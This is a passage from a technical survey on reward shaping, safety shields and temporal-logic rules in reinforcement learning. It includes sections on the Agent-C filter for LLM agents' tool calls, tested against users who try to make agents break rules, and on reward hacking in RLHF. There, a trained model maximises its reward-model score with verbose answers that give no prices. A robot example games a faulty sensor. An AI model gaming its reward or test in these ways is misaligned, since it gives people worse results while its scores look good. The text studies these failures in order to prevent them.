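A shield sits between the learner and the environment and blocks actions that could break the rule. It has to account for more than the next step, because a robot that needs a metre to stop and is moving towards a stairwell half a metre away will reach it whatever action it takes. To build the shield, a program marks the forbidden states, then marks every state in which each available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that might lead to a marked state. If the starting state is unmarked, the robot always has a permitted action and never breaks the rule, whatever the reward and even while it is still exploring.

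This guarantee holds only if the model of the environment includes every outcome that can occur, though it doesn't need exact probabilities. If a wet floor doubles the stopping distance and the model leaves this out, the shield will let the robot approach the stairs too fast. Including outcomes that never occur is safe, but the shield then blocks harmless actions too. The model needs only the details that matter for the rule, so a shield against falls can ignore what is in the parcel.

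Shields work well for "always" rules, because there is a definite moment at which an action makes a violation possible. No single action breaks an "eventually delivered" rule unless it makes delivery impossible or the designer sets a deadline, because a robot that delays for an hour may still deliver. With only the collision rule, the flat pick-up bonus would still make the robot loop forever, because it can loop without hitting anything.

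A shield and a potential work together without difficulty, because potential-based shaping also preserves the ranking of the policies that the shield permits.

### Enforcing rules on a language model's tool calls

Language-model agents act through tool calls, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. A filter needs much less knowledge of the environment to enforce rules about these calls, because the events in the rules are the agent's own actions and the filter can check each one before it happens. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach in a system called Agent-C. A typical rule is that the agent may open an order only after identifying the user, and only if that user owns the order.

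Agent-C keeps a record of all calls and their results. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula. An automatic solver then checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If one could, the call goes ahead; otherwise, Agent-C makes the model try again. With open models it can regenerate from the last acceptable part of the call, while with commercial models it has to send a new request. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error instead.

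Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant record stays compliant when an approved call is added. A rule that requires a later event, such as "close every file you open", can still be unmet when the model stops. The program marks such a run as ending in an error, and the theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without one. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the database while the agent works.

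Agent-C was tested on customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and on 34 additional tasks in which the user tries to get the agent to break the rules. The table gives percentages for the retail tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Model | Followed the rules | Completed the task | Did harm when attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7 | 25.5 | 13.7 |
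| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9 | 71.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0 | 76.5 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 0 |

The first column matches what the theorem predicts, so it mainly confirms that the program works as intended. Completed tasks rose partly because a run that finished the task but broke a rule counted as a failure. The rise still shows that the models could often find a permitted way to finish when the program rejected their first attempt. Agent-C slowed the models moderately. On ordinary tasks, Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 without it.

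The rules apply to tool calls and not to the text the user reads, so an agent can follow every rule and still wrongly tell a customer that a refund is on its way. Some rules require the user's consent, which the model records by calling a special tool. The proof covers that record, but the model could make the call even if the user hasn't agreed.

### Why a discounted reward can favour the riskier policy

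A designer who uses a rule as a reward usually wants the robot to satisfy it with the highest possible probability, but discounting can favor a policy that satisfies it less often. Suppose the robot can again throw the parcel after the pick-up, which works half the time and is worth 0.45 from s0. If the safe route now delivers the parcel ten steps after the pick-up, it is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The optimal policy is to throw, although the safe route always satisfies "eventually delivered".

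Potential-based shaping preserves this preference, because the fault is in the task reward. Raising γ above about 0.93 reverses the preference, but a longer safe route would need a higher γ, and no value below 1 works for every route. More generally, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the environment stays fixed and its probabilities are unknown, no method can translate every LTL formula into a discounted reward machine whose optimal policies are also optimal for the formula.

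Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by discounting only when the agent reaches an accepting state of the automaton, however long that takes. Throwing is then worth 0.5 and the safe route 1. But the robot has no reason to hurry, because delivering after a hundred wasted loops is also worth 1.

### What a learner cannot guarantee

Learning is harder to guarantee without a time discount. For discounted rewards, some algorithms are guaranteed to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that after a certain number of steps, the learned policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. That number depends on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on its unknown probabilities. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL objective allows such a guarantee if and only if one can always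 tell within a fixed number of steps whether a run satisfies it. "Delivered within 20 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually delivered" and "never collide" do not.

We can adapt their argument to the robot. It stands between two doors, one leading to the customer and the other to an empty lift shaft, and it doesn't know which is which. Both doors usually jam. Each attempt opens the chosen door with probability p, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. A robot that keeps trying the right door will deliver the parcel with certainty, and one that keeps trying the wrong door never will. To find out which is right, it must see at least one door open, and the chance of that in N attempts is

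1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a hundred million, a million attempts give a chance of about 1%. Otherwise the robot has to guess. For any N we choose, a small enough p makes it useless.

Discounting removes the problem and gives the learner its guarantee, but only by giving almost no weight to the distant future, which few designers would welcome. With γ = 0.9 and the same p, the right door is worth only about p/(1 − γ), or one ten-millionth, so a wrong guess barely lowers the discounted return. The low weight on the distant future is also why throwing the parcel beat the safe route.

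Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for "always" and "eventually" objectives. They also showed that no translation into discounted rewards can ensure that nearly optimal policies for the reward are nearly optimal for the rule.

Learning can still succeed under extra assumptions about the environment. For example, if the designer knows that p is at least 0.01, then 500 attempts will show an open door with probability above 99%. Yang and colleagues list such assumptions among the ways around the impossibility, along with deadlines and modified objectives. Many published methods modify the objective. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), they introduce extra parameters and match the original formula only in a limit that no actual parameter setting reaches. The impossibility applies only to learning in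 an unknown environment, so it doesn't affect a shield that the designer computes from a sound model.

### Conditions and unnamed events

An agent can satisfy a rule in ways its designer did not intend. Consider "always, if carrying, then eventually delivered":

G(carrying → F delivered)

A robot that never picks up a parcel satisfies this. Adding "eventually carrying" rules that out, which is why the formula at the start of this section requires the robot to hold the parcel. Many of Agent-C's rules have the same conditional form, so an agent that never opens an order satisfies every rule about what must happen before opening one. On the airline tasks, all the models followed the rules every time with Agent-C but completed fewer than half of the tasks.

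A rule also restricts only the events it names. The parcel formula allows the robot to drop the parcel down the stairs, as long as the robot later delivers it, because the formula has no symbol for damage. Adding one helps only if the labelling function detects damage correctly.

### Recent methods for denser feedback

Most recent work on learning from rules aims to give the agent more feedback before it has satisfied the whole rule. Shah and colleagues developed cycle experience replay (CyclER) for tasks that repeat forever, such as "keep picking up and delivering parcels". An automaton for such a task accepts a run that visits an accepting state again and again. CyclER lists the paths from one accepting visit to the next. After each episode, it finds the path along which the agent got furthest and gives 1/n for each of that path's n moves, but only once per move between accepting visits.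 The parcel robot would get 1/2 for picking up and 1/2 for delivering, but nothing for a second pick-up until it had delivered.

The best policy under these rewards provably satisfies the rule with nearly the highest possible probability, given suitable discounting and the gap assumption above. An unfinished round earns less than 1 in total, while an agent that keeps completing rounds earns about 1/(1 − γ_φ), where γ_φ is the discount per round. With γ_φ = 0.99, that is about 100, so the agent earns far more by repeatedly completing rounds than by making partial progress on one.

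The next table gives the average number of accepting visits per test run in three continuous environments. The comparison method, LCER, gives a reward only at accepting states.

| Environment | CyclER | LCER | LCER without other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat World | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Zones | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Buttons | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

When other rewards were available, LCER's agents ignored the rule completely. In Flat World they earned a task reward of 103, compared with 45 for CyclER's agents, so following the rule reduced task reward.

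*Adaptive Critic Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraint* (Xu, 2026) addresses the same conflict by changing the learner's value estimates directly. The method divides the rule into stages and raises the estimated value of the states that complete each stage, so that other rewards do not distract the agent. A feedback controller adjusts these values during training to balance the rule against the task reward. Xu proves that the method converges in random environments and reports that it clearly outperforms earlier shaping methods on both objectives. However, convergence does not prevent the agent from violating the rule during training.

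Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. "Delivered" might be 0.7 when the robot has covered 70% of the distance to the customer. "And" takes the lower of two degrees, "eventually" takes the highest so far, and "always" takes the lowest so far. At each step, their monitor gives the whole formula's current degree as the reward. They prove that the monitor computes this degree correctly and that its size grows linearly with the size of the formula, whereas an ordinary automaton can grow doubly exponentially.

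The table compares the monitors with true-or-false ones and with the reward functions supplied with each environment. The figures are average percentages of task completion over training.

| Environment | Supplied reward | True or false | Degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |

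Degrees helped most in control tasks such as Acrobot, where an agent swings up a jointed arm. They helped less in small grid worlds, where the straight-line distance to the goal ignores obstacles. In at least one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the completion score averaged the same quantities that the monitor rewarded, so the score favours the monitor.

The correctness theorem covers the degree itself, not the policy learned when the degree is used as the reward. Suppose the parcel robot stops within 10% of the customer. "Eventually delivered" then has a degree of 0.9 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If delivery ends the episode, the robot receives only 1 for delivering, so it gets more reward by never arriving. Using the degree as a potential that is zero at the end of the episode would keep the feedback and remove this incentive.

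Adalat and Belardinelli treat "always" rules more strictly. After a violation, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode, whatever else the agent achieves. Losing all future reward is a strong deterrent early in an episode but a weak one near the end, when little reward remains.

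## Training experiments with potentials and capped rewards

Ng, Harada and Russell tested potential-based shaping in 1999 in small gridworlds, where an agent had to reach a goal and received a reward of −1 for every step. With a potential based on a rough estimate of the remaining distance, the agent learned faster than without shaping, even when they halved the potential. In tasks this small, a learner eventually finds the optimal policy even without shaping. In larger tasks, the training budget often runs out first, and the invariance theorem doesn't determine which policy the learner has at that point.

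### Matching a potential to the learner

A potential can rank all states correctly and still fail to help. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why by looking at a Q-learner's first steps. Suppose every entry in its table starts at the same value Q₀. When the learner first tries an action, the entry for that action rises if

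R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls if the left side is smaller. An action whose entry rises becomes the learner's favourite in that state. For the potential to guide the learner early on, steps towards higher potential should therefore pass this test and all other steps should fail it.

The first experiment used the most favourable potential, Φ = V*, in a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the goal. With this potential, optimal actions earn 0 and all others earn less. An agent whose value table started at 0 soon learned the route to the goal, and a starting value 0.01 away from zero made its performance steadier. Agents that started from 1 or −1 did not learn the route within 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 makes every action turn out worse than its estimate, so the agent has to try all of them, often several times. If the table starts at −1, even a poor action can turn out better than its estimate,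 and the agent then keeps choosing it.

A designer can easily change the starting values of a table, but not those of a neural network. Müller and Kudenko therefore change the potential. Adding the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final one adds b to the reward for every step except the last. If r is the usual task reward per step, the choice

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

reduces the test to whether F is positive.

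In their main gridworld experiment, they based the potential on the true distance to the goal and trained five agents for each combination of offset and starting value. With a reward of 1 at the goal, only the agents with the matching offset learned the optimal path within 250,000 steps. The theorem also covers the other offsets, so shaping did not change the optimal policy for those agents either.

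When every step gave a reward of −1 instead, the matching offset was again the only one that clearly helped, but some runs converged quickly and others did not converge at all. With γ = 0.95 and a table of zeros, the matching offset is −20. The final state must have a potential of zero to preserve the optimal policy, so the offset adds 20 to the reward for the last step, even when the episode ends only because it has reached its 250-step limit. Some agents that had not yet found the goal therefore kept returning to the place where time had run out before.

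The offset also mattered for neural networks, which Müller and Kudenko trained ten times per setting on two standard control tasks. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley and each step gives a reward of −1, the agents solved the task reliably only with offsets of 0 and 1, and 1 worked better, as the formula predicts. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and each step gives a reward of 1, agents did better with offsets of zero or less than without shaping. With positive offsets, they hardly learned to balance the pole.

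An offset cannot correct a potential that is too large. Suppose the parcel robot's table starts at zero and Φ(s1) = 2. Delivering the parcel then earns 1 − 2 = −1, so after the first delivery, delivering looks worse than putting the parcel down, which the robot may not have tried yet. Delivering is still optimal because putting the parcel down is worth −1.19, but the robot has to learn this. To avoid this problem, a potential should stay below the reward for reaching the goal.

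Discounting causes another problem for potentials that rise in small steps. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 0.9 to 0.905 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.9, or about −0.004, which penalizes the learner for making progress. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem with potentials that grow exponentially. Others leave out the γ.

### Tuning rewards for a running robot

Jeon, Heim and colleagues dropped the discount in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) because training was unstable with it. They trained a simulated humanoid to run by controlling its ten leg joints. The task reward measured how well the robot followed speed and turning commands, with penalties for falls, jerky movements and strain on the joints. The shaping terms encouraged an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetric legs. One version added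 these terms directly to the reward at every step, and another used them as potentials.

They acknowledge that leaving out γ gives up policy invariance. We can see how much it gives up by splitting the shaping reward:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping. The rest is a direct reward, but with γ = 0.99 it is only 1% of Φ. After allowing for the different weights in the two versions, this leftover reward is 100 to 500 times weaker than the corresponding direct reward.

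Training was run ten times each with potentials, with direct shaping and without shaping. All three versions reached similar task returns within 1,000 updates. The potentials gave slightly higher returns slightly sooner, and their variance between runs was 0.95, against 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 without shaping. The unshaped robots ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Since the robots trained with potentials earned more under the same task reward, the unshaped robots had probably got stuck with a suboptimal gait.

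The clearest difference appeared when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When direct rewards had large weights, the robot maximised the shaping terms at the expense of running. The reward for an upright torso was especially harmful, because a running body has to lean and sway. With potentials, the task return changed far less. Even at the tuned weights, direct shaping kept the body at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the suggested height, while the robot trained with potentials averaged 0.639 metres. A designer who uses potentials can therefore choose the weights less carefully, which may matter more in practice than a small gain in speed.

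### Potentials from models that make mistakes

Progress in opening a microwave is harder to put into a formula than a robot's height, so researchers now ask pretrained models to judge it. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a model that reads both images and text compares two pictures of a robot arm and picks the one closer to the goal. A second network learns from these choices to give each picture a number. The experiments compare adding this number directly to the task reward with using it as a potential, which stays below 0.9 because success earns 1.

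For each task, the experimenters ran each method five times and checked 10,000 of the model's answers against measured distances. A model that always picks the same picture would be right 49.5% of the time. The table leaves out answers in which the model chose neither picture.

| Task | Correct answers (%) | Added directly | Used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open window | 54.7 | Helped | Helped |
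| Press button | 59.4 | Hindered learning | Helped |
| Flip light switch | 60.4 | Hindered learning | Helped |
| Turn burner knob | 70.2 | Hindered learning | Helped |
| Open microwave | 75.3 | Helped | Helped |

The direct reward helped with the window, where the model's accuracy was 54.7%, and hindered with the burner, where accuracy was 70.2%, so accuracy alone does not explain where the reward did harm. Which pictures the model gets wrong probably also matters. On two further tasks, opening a drawer and a door, the model did no better than chance. Agents with the potential still learned slightly faster than agents without shaping, while the direct reward could push returns below those of unshaped training.

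To test the effect of a thoroughly wrong potential, the experimenters replaced the model with a program that had the right answers but gave wrong ones at a chosen rate. They trained 20 agents per rate on the door task. When most answers were wrong, the agents did worse than unshaped agents early in training because the potential steered them away from the door. They later recovered, and even agents that received only wrong answers learned to open it. In this experiment, a wrong potential slowed learning but did not leave the agents with a worse policy. They eventually did better than the unshaped agents, perhaps because the misleading potential made them explore more.

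The agents could recover because the task reward still told them when the door was open. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, tested a method without that safeguard. A language model ranks pairs of consecutive states, and a network learns a score σ from the rankings. The reward for a step is then

σ(new state) − σ(old state)

and there is no task reward at all. If these rewards cancelled completely, as in potential-based shaping, the agent would have nothing to learn. But the score of the last state remains in the sum. This boundary term is what guides Lin's agents, so an error in the final scores can change what they learn.

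Lin compared score differences with direct use of the scores in three grid worlds, with five runs each. In the Lock task, where the agent needs a key to reach the goal, GPT-4 ranked 98% of pairs correctly and Llama-3 70B 89%. Agents trained on score differences from these two models usually learned faster than agents that received the scores directly. Mixtral ranked 65% of pairs correctly and Llama-3 8B 54%, and neither use of their scores produced a policy that solved the task. Mixtral was right more often than the model that judged the window, button and light-switch tasks, where potentials helped. The missing task reward may therefore explain Mixtral's failure, though the tasks and learners also differ.

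Asking a model to rank the same two states several times can help. If its answers are inconsistent, the network learns similar scores for the two states, and the reward for moving between them is close to zero. In a simulation with 60% correct rankings, agents trained on one answer per pair failed, while agents trained on ten came close to the optimal return, averaged over three runs. The simulated errors were random, and with ten independent answers the majority is wrong only about 17% of the time and tied about 20%. Repetition would not help a model that misreads a scene the same way every time.

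In one case, a simulated one-legged hopper, agents also learned less well from score differences than from direct scores when Lin used the two weaker models. Lin attributes this to the question, which asked the models to compare the hopper's speed in consecutive states and which the weaker models could not handle well. Their rankings encouraged the hopper to move faster, when it only had to move forward without falling.

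### Ordered subgoals and a fixed set of recordings

Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, ask a language model for more than comparisons. It lists the subgoals of a task in order and assigns every state to a stage k, from 1 to K. If an episode may last at most T steps, the potential at step t is

Φ = −(t/T) × (1/k)

This penalises delay less in later stages. The learner cannot explore and trains only on 1,000 recorded attempts. In the two harder tasks, about half of the attempts succeed.

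In two simple grid worlds, all the methods Gu and colleagues compared learned the shortest path, and the potential only reduced the number of training rounds. The harder tasks required a ball to roll through a maze. After 2,000 rounds, they tested each policy 100 times. Adding the potential to the same learning algorithm raised its success rate from 24% to 68% in the U-shaped maze and from 17% to 55% in a larger maze. A method that imitates the recordings with the help of the same subgoals reached 58% in the larger maze but took about 26 more steps on average.

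The potential is said to preserve the optimal policy, but it is not zero at the goal. An episode that ends after N steps in stage k therefore keeps a boundary term of −γ^N × N/(Tk). This is harmless in a deterministic maze, because success still has a higher return than failure, and short routes still have higher returns than long ones. When outcomes are uncertain, the term can change which route is best. For example, suppose γ = 0.999, T = 500 and K = 5. A slow route always succeeds after 400 steps, while a fast route succeeds after 100 steps with probability 0.72 and otherwise runs out of time in the last stage. Under the task reward, the slow route has the higher expected return, 0.67 compared with 0.65. Adding the shaping reward reverses the order, giving the fast route 0.59 and the slow route 0.56.

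Gu and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes in the subgoals by using lists from four language models. Two of the lists led through dead ends, including the one from ChatGPT 5.0, their default model. They report competitive success rates with all four lists, which shows some tolerance for errors. But all the policies had the same amount of training on fixed recordings, so a lower success rate could mean slower learning or a policy that more training would not improve.

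### Generated rewards without a guarantee

In these experiments, the models supplied numbers for a formula the researchers had fixed. Wang and colleagues instead let a language model write the whole shaping reward as a program, so no invariance theorem applies. In DoorKey-8×8, agents averaged 58.3% success over ten runs with one program each, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Most of the spread came from the programs rather than the training. When the researchers trained agents with one program and ten random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

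Wang and colleagues found two common kinds of fault in the programs. Some represented the environment incorrectly, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Others gave so much reward for routine behaviour that the task reward had little influence. One program, for example, gave 0.02 for every forward action. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always chooses "forward" collects a discounted total of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. Unless the program also gave a large bonus at the goal, it changed the optimal policy, and longer training would only have made the agent better at collecting the wrong reward.

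To fix this, they trained an agent for 500 episodes, reported the results to the language model with warnings about likely faults, and asked for a better program, up to three times. This produced the high success rate in DoorKey-8×8 mentioned earlier. In KeyCorridor, where the agent must find the key to a locked room, average success rose from 31.2% to 86.7%. Longer training with the first programs did not reach the same success rates.

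Control experiments show which parts of the remedy mattered.

| What the language model received | DoorKey-8×8 (%) | KeyCorridor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Results and specific warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| Results and a general list of faults | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Results only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| No feedback, best of three programs kept | 92.3 | 60.1 |

A general list of faults to avoid produced much of the improvement, as did writing three programs and keeping the best. The misreadings of the environment disappeared when the first request fully described the actions and data. When the language model had both this description and the list of faults from the start, the gain from later corrections varied between models and tasks. None of six such comparisons showed a statistically reliable gain after adjustment for multiple tests.

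The warnings could also be wrong. The test for excessive shaping flagged high reward combined with a low success rate. In running tasks, which have no defined moment of success, it always raised an alarm, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. Replacing the test stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve the results. Even in LavaGap, a grid world where the test applied, the refined programs reached only 54.4% success, compared with 64.4% for agents without shaping. Such checks can find faults in a particular program, but a program that passes them still has no guarantee.

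### Ceilings on a learned reward

When developers train a language model on human preferences, even the main reward is an estimate. A reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, scores each new response, and the language model learns to increase that score. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas compare. The trained model praises the beaches and hotels at length and gives no prices.

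"Shaping" here means changing the score, not adding a reward to a known task reward. Fu and colleagues first trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on good example responses, then used the result as both the starting point and the reference model. They measured quality by the win rate, the share of test prompts for which another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the new response above the reference model's.

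Training usually includes a penalty for diverging from the reference model, which grows as the trained model makes words much more likely than the reference model would. In the experiment, raising the weight of this penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the average score and raised the win rate. Capping the score, for example by replacing every score above 5 with 5, had a similar effect, and lower caps helped more.

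Suppose a good answer scores 5 and a string of impressive words scores 9. The good answer has a penalty of 0.1 because it is close to what the reference model would write, while the string of words has a penalty of 2. Without a ceiling, the totals are 4.9 and 7, so the model learns to write the string of words. A ceiling of 5 on the score lowers the second total to 3. The ceiling alone would make the two answers equal, just as a cap on total reward left the parcel robot indifferent between looping and delivering, but the penalty puts the good answer ahead. A fluent but false answer that scored 5 with a penalty of 0.05 would beat the good answer with or without the ceiling.

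Lower ceilings therefore help for two empirical reasons: very high scores from this reward model were poor evidence of quality, and the reference model already wrote reasonable answers. Fu and colleagues checked the first by converting the scores into predicted probabilities that a response would beat the reference. The predictions matched the measured win rates fairly well up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that.

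Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the sharp ceiling with a curve that flattens gradually:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

where r is the response's score and r_ref the score of a response from the reference model. The reward always lies between 0 and 1. If r_ref is 0, the scores of 5 and 9 become 0.9933 and 0.9999, so the string of words gains less than 0.007 over the good answer and even a small penalty outweighs that. But the curve never stops rising. Without the penalty, the response with the highest score would still be the best choice, so PAR doesn't remove the fault from the reward. It makes exploiting the fault hardly worthwhile.

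The next table compares several methods after one pass through the training data. The win rates are from the AlpacaEval benchmark, corrected for response length. The last column gives the average rating on another benchmark, MT-Bench, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no further training | 50.0 | 4.6 |
| Original score | 0.1 | 1.9 |
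| Score clipped to a moving range | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7 | 4.7 |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0 | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.1 |

The clipped score failed despite its upper limit. The limit was one standard deviation above the running average, so it rose with the scores, which probably explains the failure. During a second pass through the data, win rates fell for the rescaled score and the averaged reward model but stayed high for PAR.

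Further tests on other models and training algorithms gave mixed results. The win rate of the larger Gemma2-9B fell to zero with the original score, and PAR prevented this. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. Under group relative policy optimisation, it won about 84% of comparisons with the original score and 81% with PAR. For Llama-3.1-8B under the same algorithm, PAR slowed the decline but did not stop it. Fu and colleagues link PAR's smaller benefit there to the fact that this algorithm has no separate value-estimating network for large rewards to destabilise. The algorithm also divides by the spread of scores in each group, which may reduce PAR's benefit by magnifying the small differences it leaves between high-scoring responses.

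Fu and colleagues do prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². This bound is a million with their γ of 0.999, and it concerns the noise in the training signal rather than which responses are good. They also found that PAR hardly improved the best version of the model reached during training. Its main benefit was that the model stayed good for longer, which gave the developer more time to stop. A potential is meant to help the learner reach the optimal policy, whereas with a faulty score the aim is to stop before the model finds it.

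### Testing a guarantee by training

Policy invariance is a claim about all policies, while a training run yields only one policy or a series of them. The agents that failed with Müller and Kudenko's badly chosen offsets therefore do not disprove the theorem. Successful runs are only weak evidence for it. If five runs all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level, and if 20 runs all succeed, it could still be as high as 14%. More runs would narrow this range for the potential and task tested, but would not extend the result to others.

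Experiments can show more clearly that a shaping reward is not of the invariant kind. The experimenter runs two policies from the same starting state and records their discounted returns with and without the shaping reward. If one policy is reliably better under R + F and the other under R, the shaping has reversed their order, which a potential that is zero at the end of every episode cannot do. The test would catch a boundary term like the one in STO-RL if the experimenter happened to compare the slow route with the fast one, and a missing γ if the error were large enough to reverse the order. A reversal does not prove that the best policy has changed, since some third policy may be optimal with and without shaping. In a task as small as the parcel robot's, the experimenter can settle that question by computing the optimal policies for R and R + F without training an agent.

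## When the task is described wrongly: what the proofs leave untouched

Computing the optimal policies for R and R + F shows whether shaping changed them, but not whether R describes the right task. The invariance theorem has the same limit. It guarantees that errors in the potential are harmless once training has found an optimal policy, but it leaves errors in the task reward unchanged. In a slightly longer version of the parcel robot's task, the parcel never arrives even though all three safeguards hold.

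### A parcel dropped in the corridor

After picking up the parcel, the robot now has to carry it along a corridor before delivering it. Delivery takes three steps instead of two and is worth 0.9² = 0.81. On its second step, the robot can instead drop the parcel in the corridor, which is worth nothing. But the camera is faulty and registers a parcel on the corridor floor as "delivered". The episode then ends with a reward of 1, one step earlier than after a real delivery, so the drop has a recorded return of 0.9.

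We can give the robot the best potential for the intended task, which is the true value of each state. These values are 0.81 before the pick-up, 0.9 after it, 1 at the end of the corridor and 0 once the episode is over.

| Policy | Labels | Recorded return | Recorded return with the potential | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | carrying, carrying, delivered | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Drop in the corridor | carrying, delivered | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
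| Pick up and put back forever | carrying, nothing, carrying, … | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |

Dropping the parcel gives a return that is higher by 0.09 with or without the potential. Any other potential that is zero at the end of the episode leaves this difference unchanged, because it subtracts Φ(s0) from every return. A designer could reverse the ranking by giving the corridor floor a final potential of −1, but a designer who knew to do that could correct the reward instead.

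A cap of 1 on the total reward also changes nothing, because both returns are already below 1. Limiting the shaping reward does not help either, because even without shaping the robot earns its full recorded return and none of the intended return of 0.81.

The drop is labeled "carrying" and then "delivered", with no collision, so the automaton for the parcel rule reaches its success state. A shield against collisions would also allow the drop.

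### Why the two kinds of error differ

The recorded reward is R + E, where R is the reward the designer intended and E is the error. Here E is 1 for a drop in the corridor and 0 for every other step. E is added to R just as a shaping reward is, but nobody designed it, and nobody removes it when training ends.

A mistake in the potential shifts every policy's return from s0 by the same amount, whereas E adds 0.9 to the return of the policy that drops the parcel and nothing to the others. More experience does not help, because E changes the values the learner converges to.

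The inequality for bounded shaping also applies to E. The robot can lose at most 0.9 of intended return, and it loses 0.81. But the designer can enforce a limit on a bonus only if they know when the program adds it, and nobody knows when the program adds E.

Some errors in the reward are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues give the exact condition. The recorded reward R̂ has the same optimal policies as R if and only if there is a function Ψ on states such that

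E[R̂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R. (The E here is the average over next states, not the error.) Ψ plays the part of the value function for the recorded task. For the robot, equality along the delivery route fixes Ψ at 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the condition for the drop is then that its recorded reward be less than 0.9. A camera that gave half credit for a parcel on the floor would leave delivery optimal.

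The condition depends on the transition probabilities, so a reward function can satisfy it in a simulator and violate it in the building. For example, the earlier change of +1 for a throw that lands in the bin and −1 for a miss averages zero when half the throws land. If a new arm raises that share to 90%, every throw earns an extra 0.8 on average. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ between training and use, a reward function that was faultless in training can give that action any average reward.

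The effect of a wrong label also depends on where the label enters the reward. If the customer's signature triggers the reward of 1 and the camera affects only the potential, the same camera fault only lengthens training, provided the potential is zero at the end. So a designer with one reliable sensor and one doubtful one should use the reliable one for the reward.

### Four ways to get the description wrong

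The corridor fault is one of four kinds of error in a semantic representation.

| Error | Example | Effect | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact detected wrongly | "Delivered" for a parcel on the corridor floor | Reward and rule both accept the drop | A second sensor or a person who checks |
| A fact missing from the vocabulary | No symbol for a damaged parcel | Reward and rule treat broken and intact parcels alike | Complaints about runs with faultless labels |
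| Different situations merged into one symbol | "Delivered" at either of two customers' doors | The wrong address earns as much as the right one | Equal labels followed by different outcomes |
| A formula that does not express what the designer meant | "Eventually delivered and eventually charging", for a robot that should charge last | The robot may charge first and run flat after the delivery | Analysis of the formula, or examples of runs that satisfy it |

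Potentials and reward bounds keep their guarantees under all four errors, but only for the recorded reward, and neither can reveal any of the errors. Rules are more vulnerable because they use labels directly. If the detector misses a person in the corridor, a shield can permit a collision it is meant to prevent. If a fact is missing, the shield cannot check it. Merging several situations into one symbol does less harm if the shield's model includes every outcome that could follow in any of them, although the shield then blocks more than it needs to. If the formula is wrong, the shield still enforces it exactly as written.

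Missing facts and merged symbols can be detected if the reward comes from a source other than the labels. If two runs have identical labels but one customer pays and the other refuses, the labels fail the requirement in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, and the vocabulary needs another symbol. This contradiction can never arise if the program computes the reward from the labels.

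### What an error rate guarantees

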